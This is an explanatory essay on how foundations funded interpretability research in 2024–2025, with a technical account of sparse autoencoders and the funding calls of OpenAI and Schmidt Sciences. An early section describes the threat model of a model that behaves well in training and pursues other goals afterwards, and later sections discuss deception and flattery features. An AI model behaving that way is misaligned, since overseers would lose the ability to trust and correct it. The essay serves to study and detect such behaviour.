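# Philanthropic Grantmaking for Interpretability Research, 2024–2025

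## Interpretability research, its funders and how they give money

Interpretability research tries to explain or predict what a neural network does from its internal workings. Training adjusts a network's parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers, until its outputs are good enough. Engineers can't readily tell from those numbers how the network gets from a question to an answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to reverse engineer the computations a network has learned. Much of the best-known work comes from AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Foundations also fund interpretability research at universities and nonprofits and by individuals, and in 2024 and 2025 they had to judge how much the companies' results should influence their grants.

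### Why people worried about misaligned AI want it

A misaligned AI system pursues goals nobody gave it. The researcher Chris Olah explained how interpretability could help with such systems in a text for a 2021 call by the foundation Open Philanthropy, which Bergal and Beckstead (2021) published under the title *Interpretability*. Olah started from the premise that testing catches only the safety problems someone has thought to test for. A model can also behave well on inputs that resemble its training data and fail on others. In the extreme case, it recognizes that it is in training, behaves well for that reason, and pursues other goals afterwards. Its outputs during testing would then look the same as those of an aligned model.

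Programmers have a milder version of this problem with ordinary software, and they handle it by reading the code. Olah compared a network's parameters to the low-level machine instructions of a program whose source code is missing. If researchers could translate them back into algorithms a person can follow, auditors could look for problems that tests had missed. Some evidence suggested that this can work. Researchers who examined CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images and text, found neurons that responded to religion, pregnancy, mental health and other personal attributes, and one for Asian culture that made the phrase "I feel pressured" more likely. Finding bias is very different from finding a hidden goal, and Olah offered the example only as a proof of concept.

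A neural network computes in layers, and an activation is the list of numbers that one layer produces for one input. For the word "Paris", that list might contain a few thousand numbers. A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that the network represents internally. In InceptionV1, an image classifier that Olah and others studied closely, one neuron detects wheels and feeds another that detects cars. Most features are harder to find because, as Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) put it, they are not easily visible from the activations.

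A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a chosen property, such as whether the sentence the model just produced is false. Steering means changing a model's behavior by altering its activations while it runs. For example, a researcher might add the pattern typical of French text and get a French answer to an English question. Probing and steering are white-box methods because they need access to the model's internals. A black-box method uses only inputs and outputs, such as asking a chatbot the same question in a hundred wordings and comparing the replies. Anyone who can query a model can use black-box methods, so a white-box method needs some advantage over them to justify the extra work.

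### The funders

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), but the Tuna and Moskovitz fortune remained its main source of money. On November 18, 2025, it renamed itself Coefficient Giving. In the announcement, it said it had helped the couple give away over $4 billion across all causes (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Other donors supplied more than $100 million in 2024.

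In the same announcement, the staff say they can often estimate what a dollar achieves in global health. They find such formal estimates less useful for catastrophic risks, so they compare those grants qualitatively and rely on program officers' judgment. Interpretability grants belong to the second group. Nobody can estimate how much risk a given paper averts, so a striking result from a laboratory could easily sway the decision.

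Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt founded Schmidt Sciences in 2024 to bring together their giving to science. Its five areas are AI and advanced computing, astrophysics, biosciences, climate, and the workings of science. According to its *FAQs*, it takes no unsolicited proposals, and researchers apply through its open calls. An interpretability researcher with an idea therefore has to wait for a call that fits it or for the foundation to approach them.

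The smaller funders give money in other ways. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million between 2017 and its closure in 2026, according to its parent organization, EA Funds. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a panel of recommenders scores applications with the help of a simulation app, and the donors, chiefly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, make the final decisions. Manifund runs a website where donors, and experts with budgets, fund projects and publish their reasons.

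### Who chooses the research

Under a request for proposals (RFP), the funder publishes a description of the research it wants and applicants design projects to fit, so whoever drafts the call has a lot of influence over what gets done. In 2021 Open Philanthropy asked applicants for two to five pages, a budget, and an explanation of how the result would help avoid the failures it feared. For its $40 million call of February 2025, it first asked for a 300-word expression of interest, then invited some applicants to send more.

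A funder can make a direct grant without issuing a call for proposals. If its staff like a researcher's program of work, they pay for it. The researcher sets the questions, and the funder mostly chooses whom to support, though it can decline to renew the grant.

Fellowships give researchers more freedom to choose their work because they support a person rather than a project. Open Philanthropy compiled reading lists on alignment for its AI Fellowship, which supported doctoral students, but told applicants that it strongly expected fellows to find lines of work very different from the listed papers.

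In a training program, a mentor usually chooses the project. The best-known example is MATS, originally the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, which brings junior researchers to Berkeley for about ten weeks of supervised work. Each of its streams has a research agenda and one or more mentors. Candidates apply to a particular mentor, who reviews the application independently, and MATS (2025) warned applicants that mentors differ a good deal in how much they influence the choice of project. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes some of these differences. In a cybersecurity stream, the mentors assign the direction and leave the tactics to the scholar. In another stream, a mentor proposes several projects and will consider others. In the largest shared stream, Anthropic runs a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the nonprofit Redwood Research and other groups pitch projects.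 The scholars rank the projects, and whoever pitched a project becomes its main supervisor. A foundation that pays for a place in a stream like that lets laboratory staff set much of the agenda, whatever it thinks of their published results.

A stream's label also doesn't determine what kind of research the money funds. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, tells applicants to the same program that they can study a model's internals in depth or use the black-box method of simply reading and editing the reasoning the model writes out, depending on which suits the problem.

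In regranting, a donor gives a budget to a chosen expert, the regrantor, who makes grants without a committee. The FTX Future Fund pioneered the model and distributed about $100 million through it in six months, before the collapse of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange ended the fund in 2022. Manifund copied the model in 2023 on a much smaller scale, with 14 regrantors who had between $50,000 and $400,000 each. Manifund can veto a grant for any reason but says it strongly defers to the regrantor. Manifund (2025) announced that its regrantors for 2025 included Nanda and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception.

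The Long-Term Future Fund also relied on working researchers. Its managers spent most of their time on the kind of work they funded rather than on grantmaking. In the fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, its outgoing head defended this by arguing that full-time grantmakers rarely develop deep views of a technical field. The drawback, as a reader pointed out in a comment, is that grantmakers often know the applicants.

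### Interpretability funding before 2024

Interpretability first appears in Open Philanthropy's grants in March 2017, when the funder contributed $25,000 to a prize for clear explanations of machine learning. The online journal Distill was setting up the prize with money from Olah, DeepMind and others. According to Open Philanthropy's *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*, staff thought clearer explanations might make machine learning more interpretable over time, but this "was not a major consideration".

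Distill later published the Circuits thread, a series of articles in which Olah and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, worked out what small groups of connected neurons in InceptionV1 were computing. They called these groups circuits. This work led Open Philanthropy to include interpretability as one of four research directions in its October 2021 call for projects on aligning deep learning systems, alongside measuring risks, improving human feedback, and making models truthful. Anyone could apply for up to $1 million over two years, and proposals were due on January 10, 2022.

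Asya Bergal and Nick Beckstead ran the call, and Olah wrote the interpretability section. He had led interpretability research at OpenAI and had just co-founded Anthropic. He asked for research that maps a network's parameters to algorithms a person can understand, and preferred a rigorous account of one narrow part to a looser account of the whole. Methods had to work on standard networks, be able to find algorithms nobody had guessed in advance, and not require drastically more effort as models grew.

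The long-range goal was to understand one modern network completely. Olah suggested several ways to tell whether somebody had done this. The most demanding was to rebuild the network with handwritten parameters, from the theory alone. Researchers had roughly managed this for the circuits that detect curves in InceptionV1, but had not come close for anything larger. By Olah's estimate, they understood about 30% of InceptionV1's neurons, and the largest circuit anyone had reverse engineered had about 50,000 parameters, many orders of magnitude fewer than a language model.

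Open Philanthropy was therefore particularly keen on proposals for scaling the approach up. One hope was that regularities in networks would shorten the work. In the early layers of image models, many neurons are rotated or rescaled copies of one another, and recognizing this simplifies some circuits by as much as 50 times. Another hope was that only a small part of a network matters for a given safety question, so auditors could ignore the rest. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, however, commented under Bergal and Beckstead's post that he was most enthusiastic about studying small parts of models closely, without worrying much about scalability.

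The section also highlighted polysemanticity, the tendency of some neurons to respond to several unrelated things, which came to dominate the field as a problem. An auditor can recognize bias if a neuron for "female" excites one for "nurse" and inhibits one for "doctor", but it is hard to know what to conclude if a neuron for "wheel/female/tree" excites one for "car/nurse/waterfall". One theory is that networks need to represent more features than they have neurons, so they spread each feature across many neurons. Olah asked whether researchers could "unfold" a network into a version in which each neuron had one meaning. The sparse autoencoder, the method behind the laboratories' best-known later results, was an attempt to do much the same.

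Funders looked to AI laboratories for guidance before sparse autoencoders. In 2021, a founder of one AI company described good interpretability research to a foundation's applicants, using examples largely from another AI company. The foundation had a fair reason for this, since few people knew the subject as well, and the guidance said that work unlike Circuits was also welcome.

Most of the recipients whom the foundations named were academics. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* gives a total of $16,604,737, dated April 2022, and names six recipients under interpretability:

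- David Bau (Northeastern University)
- Eugene Belilovsky (Concordia University)
- Yonatan Belinkov (Technion)
- Ruth Fong (Princeton)
- Surya Ganguli (Stanford)
- Roger Grosse (University of Toronto)

All six interpretability researchers worked at universities. An older list on Open Philanthropy's site also included Monte MacDiarmid and Kevin Wang alongside them, with no institution for either. Good Ventures names eight recipients under truthful AI and seven under human feedback. The funding total covers all the research directions, so the amount that went to interpretability is not public.

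Bau's laboratory first received Open Philanthropy funding through a call for proposals, and direct grants followed. In November 2022 Open Philanthropy gave it $562,128 over two years for research on interpreting large language models. In September 2023 it gave a further $116,072 for Sam Marks to join the laboratory as a postdoctoral researcher, according to Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. Open Philanthropy also gave Nanda $70,000 for independent research on interpretability.

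Manifund's regrantors worked with smaller sums. In 2023, they made an early grant of $25,000 to Joseph Bloom for independent work on mechanistic interpretability. They were also the first to fund Timaeus, a research group that studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training. Larger funders followed, but Manifund's *What makes a good "regrant"?* (2025) credits the early money with letting the group start months sooner.

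## What sparse autoencoders had shown by the end of 2024

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) comes close to the unfolding that Olah asked for in 2021. Lee Sharkey and colleagues published an interim report on the approach in 2022, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scaled it up over the next two years. By the end of 2024, anyone drafting a call for interpretability research could read about striking results from all three companies and about many problems, several of them reported by the companies' own researchers.

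### Superposition

In the theory of superposition, networks spread each feature across many neurons. A feature is then a direction in the space of possible activations, and a neuron responds to every feature whose direction involves it. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

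A network with two neurons has room for only two directions at right angles to each other. If it uses more, they overlap, and an input that contains one feature looks a little as if it also contained, or lacked, the others. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles, so the overlaps are small. They stay manageable as long as only a few features are active at once, which is usually the case because most features, such as those for DNA sequences or the Golden Gate Bridge, are irrelevant to most sentences.

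Superposition also assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that a network represents a feature as a direction and its intensity as the distance along that direction. Probing and steering often work, which is evidence that networks represent at least some features this way. But *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review that Schmidt Sciences commissioned, cites models that do not represent some concepts this way.

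Anthropic's researchers first tried to avoid the problem by training models without superposition. They forced most neurons to stay off most of the time, in some experiments allowing only one on at a time, and found that single neurons still had several meanings. Bricken and colleagues explain why using a model with one neuron that is either on or off. Suppose there are four equally common situations, each followed by a different word. If the neuron is on for only one of them, the model predicts that word perfectly and splits its prediction evenly among three words the rest of the time. Its average loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for two of the situations, the model always splits its prediction between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron with two meanings. The team concluded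 that it would have to decompose ordinary models after training.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train separately from the model they want to study. They run the model on a large amount of text, record the activations at one layer, and train the SAE to reproduce each activation, which is a list of numbers. Between input and output, the SAE has to express the activation as a second list, which is usually much longer but consists almost entirely of zeros. The researchers don't specify which concepts the SAE should find.

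The first half of the SAE is the encoder. For an activation *x*, it computes a strength *f* for each entry *i* in the long list:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here *w* is a list of weights the SAE has learned for that entry, and *b* is a learned offset. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so an entry is either off or has a positive strength.

The second half, the decoder, has a learned direction *d* for each entry. It multiplies each direction by its strength, adds up the results, and adds a constant *c*:

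$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

The result is the SAE's reconstruction of the original activation. Training adjusts all the weights, offsets and directions to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over billions of activations:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the SAE's version. The second is the sparsity penalty, which makes it costly to use many entries or large strengths. Researchers choose λ to set the balance. (This version assumes that every direction has length 1. Otherwise the SAE could cheat by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.)

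Researchers often call the entries themselves features, hoping they match the features the network uses. "Learned feature" is a safer term, because researchers have to check the match. They usually begin by reading the passages on which a learned feature is most active and guessing what the passages have in common. When there are millions of learned features, they give most of this work to a language model.

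### An example with three directions

Suppose a model's activations contain only two numbers, and an SAE has learned three directions: (1, 0) for sports, (−0.6, 0.8) for cooking and (−0.6, −0.8) for law. To keep things simple, the encoder's weights are the same as the directions, and the offsets and the constant are zero. Given a recipe, the model produces the activation (−3, 4). The encoder computes:

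- sports: 1 × (−3) + 0 × 4 = −3, which becomes 0
- cooking: −0.6 × (−3) + 0.8 × 4 = 5
- law: −0.6 × (−3) − 0.8 × 4 = −1.4, which becomes 0

The decoder returns 5 × (−0.6, 0.8), which is (−3, 4), so the reconstruction is perfect. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

Strengths of 1.2 for sports, 6 for cooking and 1 for law also reconstruct the activation (−3, 4) exactly, but these strengths total 8.2, so the loss would be 0.82. The reconstruction error is zero for both descriptions, so the penalty is what makes the SAE describe a recipe as only about cooking.

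In an article about what athletes eat, sports and cooking both have a strength of 5, so the activation is (5, 0) + (−3, 4) = (2, 4). The encoder gives 2 for sports, 2 for cooking and 0 for law. It identifies the right features, but both strengths are too low because the features' directions partly cancel. The decoder returns (0.8, 1.6), and the squared error is 7.2. Changing the encoder to fix this pair would make it less accurate when sports and law appear together. Real models have far more dimensions and less overlap between directions, but they also have many more features active at once.

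The penalty also pulls every strength toward zero during training. For the recipe, the SAE can reduce its loss from 0.5 to 0.4975 by assigning a strength of 4.95 instead of 5. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) avoided this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest strengths for each input. Google DeepMind's version gives each learned feature a threshold, sets strengths below it to zero, and penalizes the number of active features instead of their total strength.

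### Anthropic's first result, on a very small model

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer language model, much too weak to be useful. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 learned features on 8 billion activations of the model's 512 neurons, and looked most closely at an SAE with 4,096 features.

One of the learned features responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. When the researchers switched the feature off, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. An SAE trained on a second model, identical except for its random starting point, learned a very similar feature. No single neuron corresponded to the feature, so studying the model neuron by neuron would have missed it.

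The team had picked that example because it was easy to test. To see whether typical learned features were also readable, one author scored a sample of features and neurons without knowing which was which. The scoring covered weak activations as well as strong ones, because many neurons seem to have a single meaning when judged only by the inputs that activate them most. The median score was 12 for the learned features and 0 for the neurons, where 0 meant that the rater couldn't form a hypothesis. There was only one rater, who was on the team, but learned features also did better in tests that used Claude as the judge. Claude read an explanation of a feature and guessed which tokens the feature made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for learned features and 58% for neurons, where chance was 50%.

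To test whether the SAE had found patterns in the model or only in the text, the researchers randomly shuffled the model's parameters and trained another SAE on the shuffled model. They could make little sense of the features this second SAE learned, apart from those for single tokens.

### Results on large models

It was still unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They took activations from halfway through the model and trained three SAEs on them, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token.

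The best-known of these features responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It is active on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the SAE was trained only on text data. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its highest normal strength, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Another feature responds to errors in computer code. It is active on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence, and it also responds to mistakes such as dividing by zero. The model reported an error in correct code when the researchers forced this feature on, and when they set it to a strongly negative value, the model gave the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug.

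Some features also seem to correspond to steps in the model's reasoning. To complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, a model has to get from Bryant to Los Angeles, then to California, then to Sacramento. Templeton and colleagues switched off each active feature in turn to see which ones most affected the answer. The five with the largest effect were for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. Listing the most active features would not have revealed this, because the Lakers feature ranked 70th by activity and the California feature 97th. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and the method gave less informative results on some other prompts.

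"Scaling Monosemanticity" also compared random samples, using Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, to explain 100 learned features and 100 neurons. The features were significantly easier to explain. For 82% of the features checked, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so the SAE wasn't just relabeling neurons.

OpenAI's paper followed in June 2024. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million learned features on activations from near the end of GPT-4, collected over 40 billion tokens. Much of the paper is about making the training of large SAEs reliable. Large SAEs tend to waste capacity on dead features, which never become active. In Anthropic's largest SAE, 65% of the features were dead, so only about 12 million of its 34 million were in use. OpenAI got the share down to 7%.

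Gao and colleagues also looked for ways to measure the quality of an SAE, since a low loss doesn't guarantee useful features. They built 61 simple classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language or sentiment, and checked how well the best single learned feature did on each. The learned features did better than individual entries of the raw activations, and their scores improved during training even though SAE training used no labels. They warn that the test depends on strong assumptions about which features a model should have.

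Outside researchers couldn't do much with either company's largest SAE because the underlying models were proprietary. Google DeepMind addressed this in August 2024 by releasing *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a set of more than 400 SAEs for Gemma 2, a family of models that anyone can download. The SAEs covered every layer of the two smaller models and a few layers of the largest, and each had between about 16,000 and 1 million learned features. The team tested them by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measuring how much the model's predictions worsened. Predictions worsened less when the SAE used more features per token. They worsened more with SAEs trained on the main channel that carries information between layers than with those trained on the output of one component. Human raters found three competing SAE designs about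 equally readable.

Training Gemma Scope took more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and the team stored about 20 pebibytes (roughly 20 million gigabytes) of activations. A typical university group could not have done this with a research grant. Gemma Scope therefore made SAE research much cheaper for the people foundations were likely to fund, and probably drew more of them to the method. It also meant that academics who took up the subject would often use an AI company's tools.

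### What the reconstructions leave out

An SAE's description of a model is only as good as its reconstruction of the model's activations. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with their SAE's reconstruction, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The 90% difference in computing power overstates the loss of ability, because the last large increases in computing power bring fairly small improvements in prediction. But those improvements account for much of the difference between a leading model and its predecessors, and the SAE had lost them.

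The same SAE scores 98.2% on an older measure of how much of the model's performance survives, compared with setting all the activations at that point to zero. Zeroing them ruins the model's performance, so even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. The same limitation applies to the 2023 results from Bricken and colleagues, who used this kind of comparison to report that their main SAE preserved 79% of what the layer contributed to the model's predictions, and their largest 94.5%. They warned readers to treat these figures with considerable caution.

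Smaller models had the problem too. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues (2024) found that SAE reconstructions reduced the performance of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, by 10% when the SAEs were trained on data for a single task. Sharkey and colleagues report a 40% loss with SAEs trained on general text. Researchers have predicted much of the reconstruction error from the original activation with a simple linear formula, which suggests that SAEs systematically miss some kinds of structure.

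Larger SAEs make smaller reconstruction errors, but they cost more, and reducing error this way is useful only up to a point. An SAE with enough learned features could give every activation in its training data its own feature, which would make the reconstruction perfect without teaching researchers anything about the model.

Even the largest SAEs lacked features for many things that the models clearly knew. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often it appeared in the training data. They estimated that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion working features. An auditor may be looking for something rare, such as a plan that the model acts on only in unusual circumstances. The model might still represent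 it through a combination of more common features, but the auditor would then have to know which combination to look for.

The features an SAE finds also depend on its training text. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained on ordinary text generally had no good feature for refusing a harmful request, while SAEs trained on chat conversations did. This casts some doubt on researchers' hope that SAEs would find a network's basic units, since those units shouldn't depend on which text the researcher used.

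### Splitting and absorption

Researchers also choose how many features an SAE learns, and that choice changes what the features are. One feature in a small SAE can become several in a larger one, which is called feature splitting. In Anthropic's small model, an SAE with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. An SAE with 4,096 features had three, including one active mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third seemed random until the researchers noticed that it responded to base64 strings that encode readable text. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a single San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE became two in the next and eleven in the largest.

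Bricken and colleagues thought that getting the number of features right matters less than one might expect, because a small SAE gives a summary and a larger one adds detail, much like maps at different scales. Lieberum and colleagues were less sure. They thought it plausible that the sparsity penalty leads large SAEs to use capacity on common combinations of features they already have, such as "red triangle" on top of "red" and "triangle", instead of learning new ones. The penalty is lower for one combined feature than for two separate ones. Nobody had settled whether this makes SAEs less useful in practice.

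Feature absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, is harder to defend. A general feature stays off when a more specific feature covers the same case. For example, an SAE might have a feature that seems to respond to every word beginning with S but stays off for "snake" because a separate snake feature activates instead. The sparsity penalty also encourages this, since activating one feature incurs a smaller penalty than activating two. Bricken and colleagues had seen similar gaps in 2023, when their Arabic feature did not respond to the common prefix "al-" because a different Arabic feature was active instead.

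Absorption is a particular concern for safety. Suppose an auditor finds a feature that is active in every example of deception they try, and uses it to detect deception. If the SAE has learned a separate feature for some special kind of deception, the auditor's feature may not activate when that kind occurs, and the auditor would have had no sign of this from their examples. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they had trouble measuring how reliably a feature responds when its concept is present. They had much better evidence that the concept is present when the feature is strongly active.

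### Whether any of this helped with safety

By the end of 2024, the laboratories had shown that SAEs can find many readable features in large language models, and that altering some of these features changes the model's behavior in the expected way. They had not shown that SAEs are useful for a safety task, let alone more useful than cheaper methods.

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found features in Claude for security flaws in code, flattery, deception, bias, and the pursuit of power. When they turned up the feature for unsafe code, Claude wrote a program with a classic memory error that it otherwise avoided. When they turned up the one for flattery, it praised a user for inventing the phrase "Stop and smell the roses". The researchers cautioned that this was not a working lie detector, though press coverage or a quick reading could make it sound like one. A model needs some representation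 of lying to understand a novel, so finding a feature for lying doesn't show that the model lies. They wrote that the features they had found were plausibly useful for safety, but that they had not shown that any of them were.

To show that, researchers would have had to choose a task, such as detecting attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and compare an SAE with a good baseline. For detection, the obvious baseline is a probe, which takes far less compute to train when labeled examples are available. For changing behavior, it might be ordinary steering or a better prompt. Lieberum and colleagues called SAEs "still an immature technique" and included such comparisons in their list of open problems.

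Sharkey and colleagues mention one encouraging case, in which a single SAE feature was more accurate than the official labels on a standard language-processing dataset. They add that an SAE usually has no small set of features that captures the concept a user needs. In 2024, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether steering with SAE features could reduce social bias in a model's answers, but they did not show that steering worked better than prompting. Most of the head-to-head tests against simpler methods came in 2025, after several funders had written their calls for proposals.

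## The calls of 2024 and the review Schmidt Sciences commissioned

In December 2023, about two months after Anthropic published its results on a one-layer model, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt opened a $10 million grant program that included interpretability. In 2024, Schmidt's foundation, Schmidt Sciences, started its own program devoted to testing AI systems. Few of the projects it chose were about what happens inside a model. Over the same period, the foundation paid for a long review of mechanistic interpretability that researchers from the AI laboratories helped write.

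### The Superalignment Fast Grants

"Superalignment" was OpenAI's name for the problem of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Developers were already teaching models how to behave by having people rate their answers. *Superalignment Fast Grants*, OpenAI's announcement of the program, argued that this method would stop working. For example, if a model writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, people can't reliably judge whether the code is safe to run.

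Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and other research costs. OpenAI hoped to pay the computing money directly to the students so that they, rather than their universities, would decide how to use it. It also moved more than $2 million in planned prize money into the program, according to a note on Collin Burns's talk *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*.

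The program was meant to be quick and to attract newcomers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the OpenAI staff behind it, announced it on December 14 in For Our Posterity's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, with a deadline of February 18, 2024. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline. Recipients had to send a short email every quarter and make their results public at the end. They got access to an online discussion group with OpenAI's researchers.

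OpenAI named three main research directions. Weak-to-strong generalization is the study of what a capable model learns from a less capable supervisor, and scalable oversight means using AI to help people evaluate other AI. The third direction was interpretability, where OpenAI asked how researchers can understand a model's internals and whether they could use that understanding to build something like an "AI lie detector". An applicant could have answered the second question with a simple probe. Five months after the announcement, Anthropic's researchers found features related to deception in Claude 3 Sonnet and warned that they had not built a lie detector.

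This arrangement gave a laboratory much more influence than Olah had over Open Philanthropy's 2021 call. OpenAI wrote the whole call and ran the program, with Schmidt as a partner. The announcement doesn't say how they divided the cost.

OpenAI funded only 50 of 2,700 proposals, according to the University of Virginia. If it spent exactly $10 million on them, the average grant was $200,000. Yu Meng, a computer scientist at Virginia, received that amount to study how models can learn from incomplete or inconsistently labeled data. Some grants may have been much larger. Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*, a page in a third-party database of funders, lists superalignment awards of $950,000 each to the University of California, Berkeley, and Carnegie Mellon University in 2025, but gives no subject for either.

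At least one award went to mechanistic interpretability. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) describes a grant for Constantin Venhoff's doctoral research, supervised by Philip Torr and Christian Schroeder de Witt. Venhoff's own research agenda formed the core of the proposal. The public announcements don't show how much of the $10 million went to interpretability overall.

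OpenAI later dissolved its superalignment team, as The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) noted when covering a new program for outside researchers. OpenAI's announcement of that program (2026) gave seven examples of priority areas, which included robustness, privacy and the oversight of AI agents but not interpretability. A researcher who had taken up interpretability because of the 2023 call would have had to look elsewhere for further support.

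### A science of testing

Schmidt Sciences published a draft agenda for its SAFE-AI program (Safety Assurance through Fundamental Science in Emerging AI) in September 2024, four months after Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge result. *SAFE-AI* (2024) observed that there was still no clear way to know whether a large language model is safe. Researchers were publishing many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, but the scientific basis for them was rarely clear and new models soon outgrew them.

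Olah had turned to interpretability because of the limits of testing. Schmidt Sciences asked for better tests, based on principles that would still hold after the models changed.

None of the agenda's nine research questions is about interpretability. Several concern how to interpret test results. For example, developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities by intuition, and the foundation asked how they should set them. It also asked whether results on small or openly available models apply to the largest ones, and whether proofs about the safety of one AI agent have any bearing on a group of agents. Other questions concern how to build a realistic but harmless environment for testing agents, and how to prevent bias when one language model scores another.

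An interpretability researcher could still propose a relevant project. One of the nine questions is about contamination, where a model's training data contains the questions researchers later test it on. A high score might then show only that the model remembers the answers. Asking the model to explain its reasoning won't rule this out, because it can produce a plausible derivation of an answer it has memorized. If recalling an answer produces different activations from working it out, a probe might tell the two apart. Here interpretability would be a tool for checking tests, a much smaller role than Olah had in mind.

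Schmidt Sciences also listed research it would not fund "at this point", and gave reasons for most of it:

- Red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke a model into bad behavior, was valuable engineering in the foundation's view, but not basic science.
- Ethics, policy and governance were for separate grantmaking efforts.
- Conventional formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has some property, did not seem feasible for the important safety properties of the largest models. The British research agency ARIA also planned to fund it.
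- New methods for making models safer were excluded, including fine-tuning, adversarial training, machine unlearning and activation editing. The staff expected some of this work to come out of the research on testing anyway, and thought it would matter more in later stages.
- Catastrophic risk was excluded without a stated reason.

Activation editing is another name for steering, so the fourth exclusion covered the best-known use of SAEs. Researchers could propose to use SAE features in testing a model, but not to develop a better way of steering with them. The exclusion of catastrophic risk also ruled out Open Philanthropy's main reason for funding interpretability.

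Schmidt Sciences had decided to fund measurement before remedies, and most interpretability research didn't fit that plan. The foundation also excluded new work on fine-tuning and adversarial training, which are much older methods, and its agenda doesn't mention SAEs, so the exclusion shouldn't be read as a judgment on the laboratories' results. Still, the fact that a foundation interested in AI safety wrote an agenda without interpretability is some evidence against the view that funders were carried away by the publicity around Golden Gate Claude.

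### What the program paid for

The call for proposals was out by October 31, 2024, when Jean-Charles's *Call for Proposals* (2024) encouraged readers of the Computing Community Consortium's blog to apply. On February 11, 2025, Schmidt Sciences announced $10 million for 27 projects, an average of about $370,000 each. Its *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) named three recipients: Yoshua Bengio of Mila in Quebec; Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, who also sat on OpenAI's board; and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, a co-author of the skeptical book *AI Snake Oil*. Michael Belinsky, who led the program, said that philanthropists, companies and governments were all underfunding the science of AI safety.

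Schmidt Sciences lists the titles of all 27 projects in its *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*. Only one, "Mechanistic Interpretability to Detect Test Set Contamination", mentions interpretability. Two others might involve a model's internals. One is about the mechanism by which an attack designed for one AI model also works on another, and the other is about "mechanistic cognitive alignment" in moral decisions. Counting both would bring the total to three. Twelve titles mention agents.

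Titles are weak evidence of a project's methods, since a project on deception or harmful capabilities could use probes without mentioning them in its title. But they do show what applicants thought the foundation wanted to hear, and that the exclusions were fairly loose. Several titles mention mitigating risks or defending against attacks as well as measuring them, and one project is called "Formal Verification of Software". A good proposal on steering might have had a chance if the applicant had presented it as a way of testing something.

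The help that came with the money also suited some methods better than others. OpenAI gave recipients access to its models through an API, which lets a program send text to a model and receive its reply. This is very useful for black-box research, but it doesn't let researchers record those models' activations. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, provided computing power, which researchers could use to run open models and study their internals.

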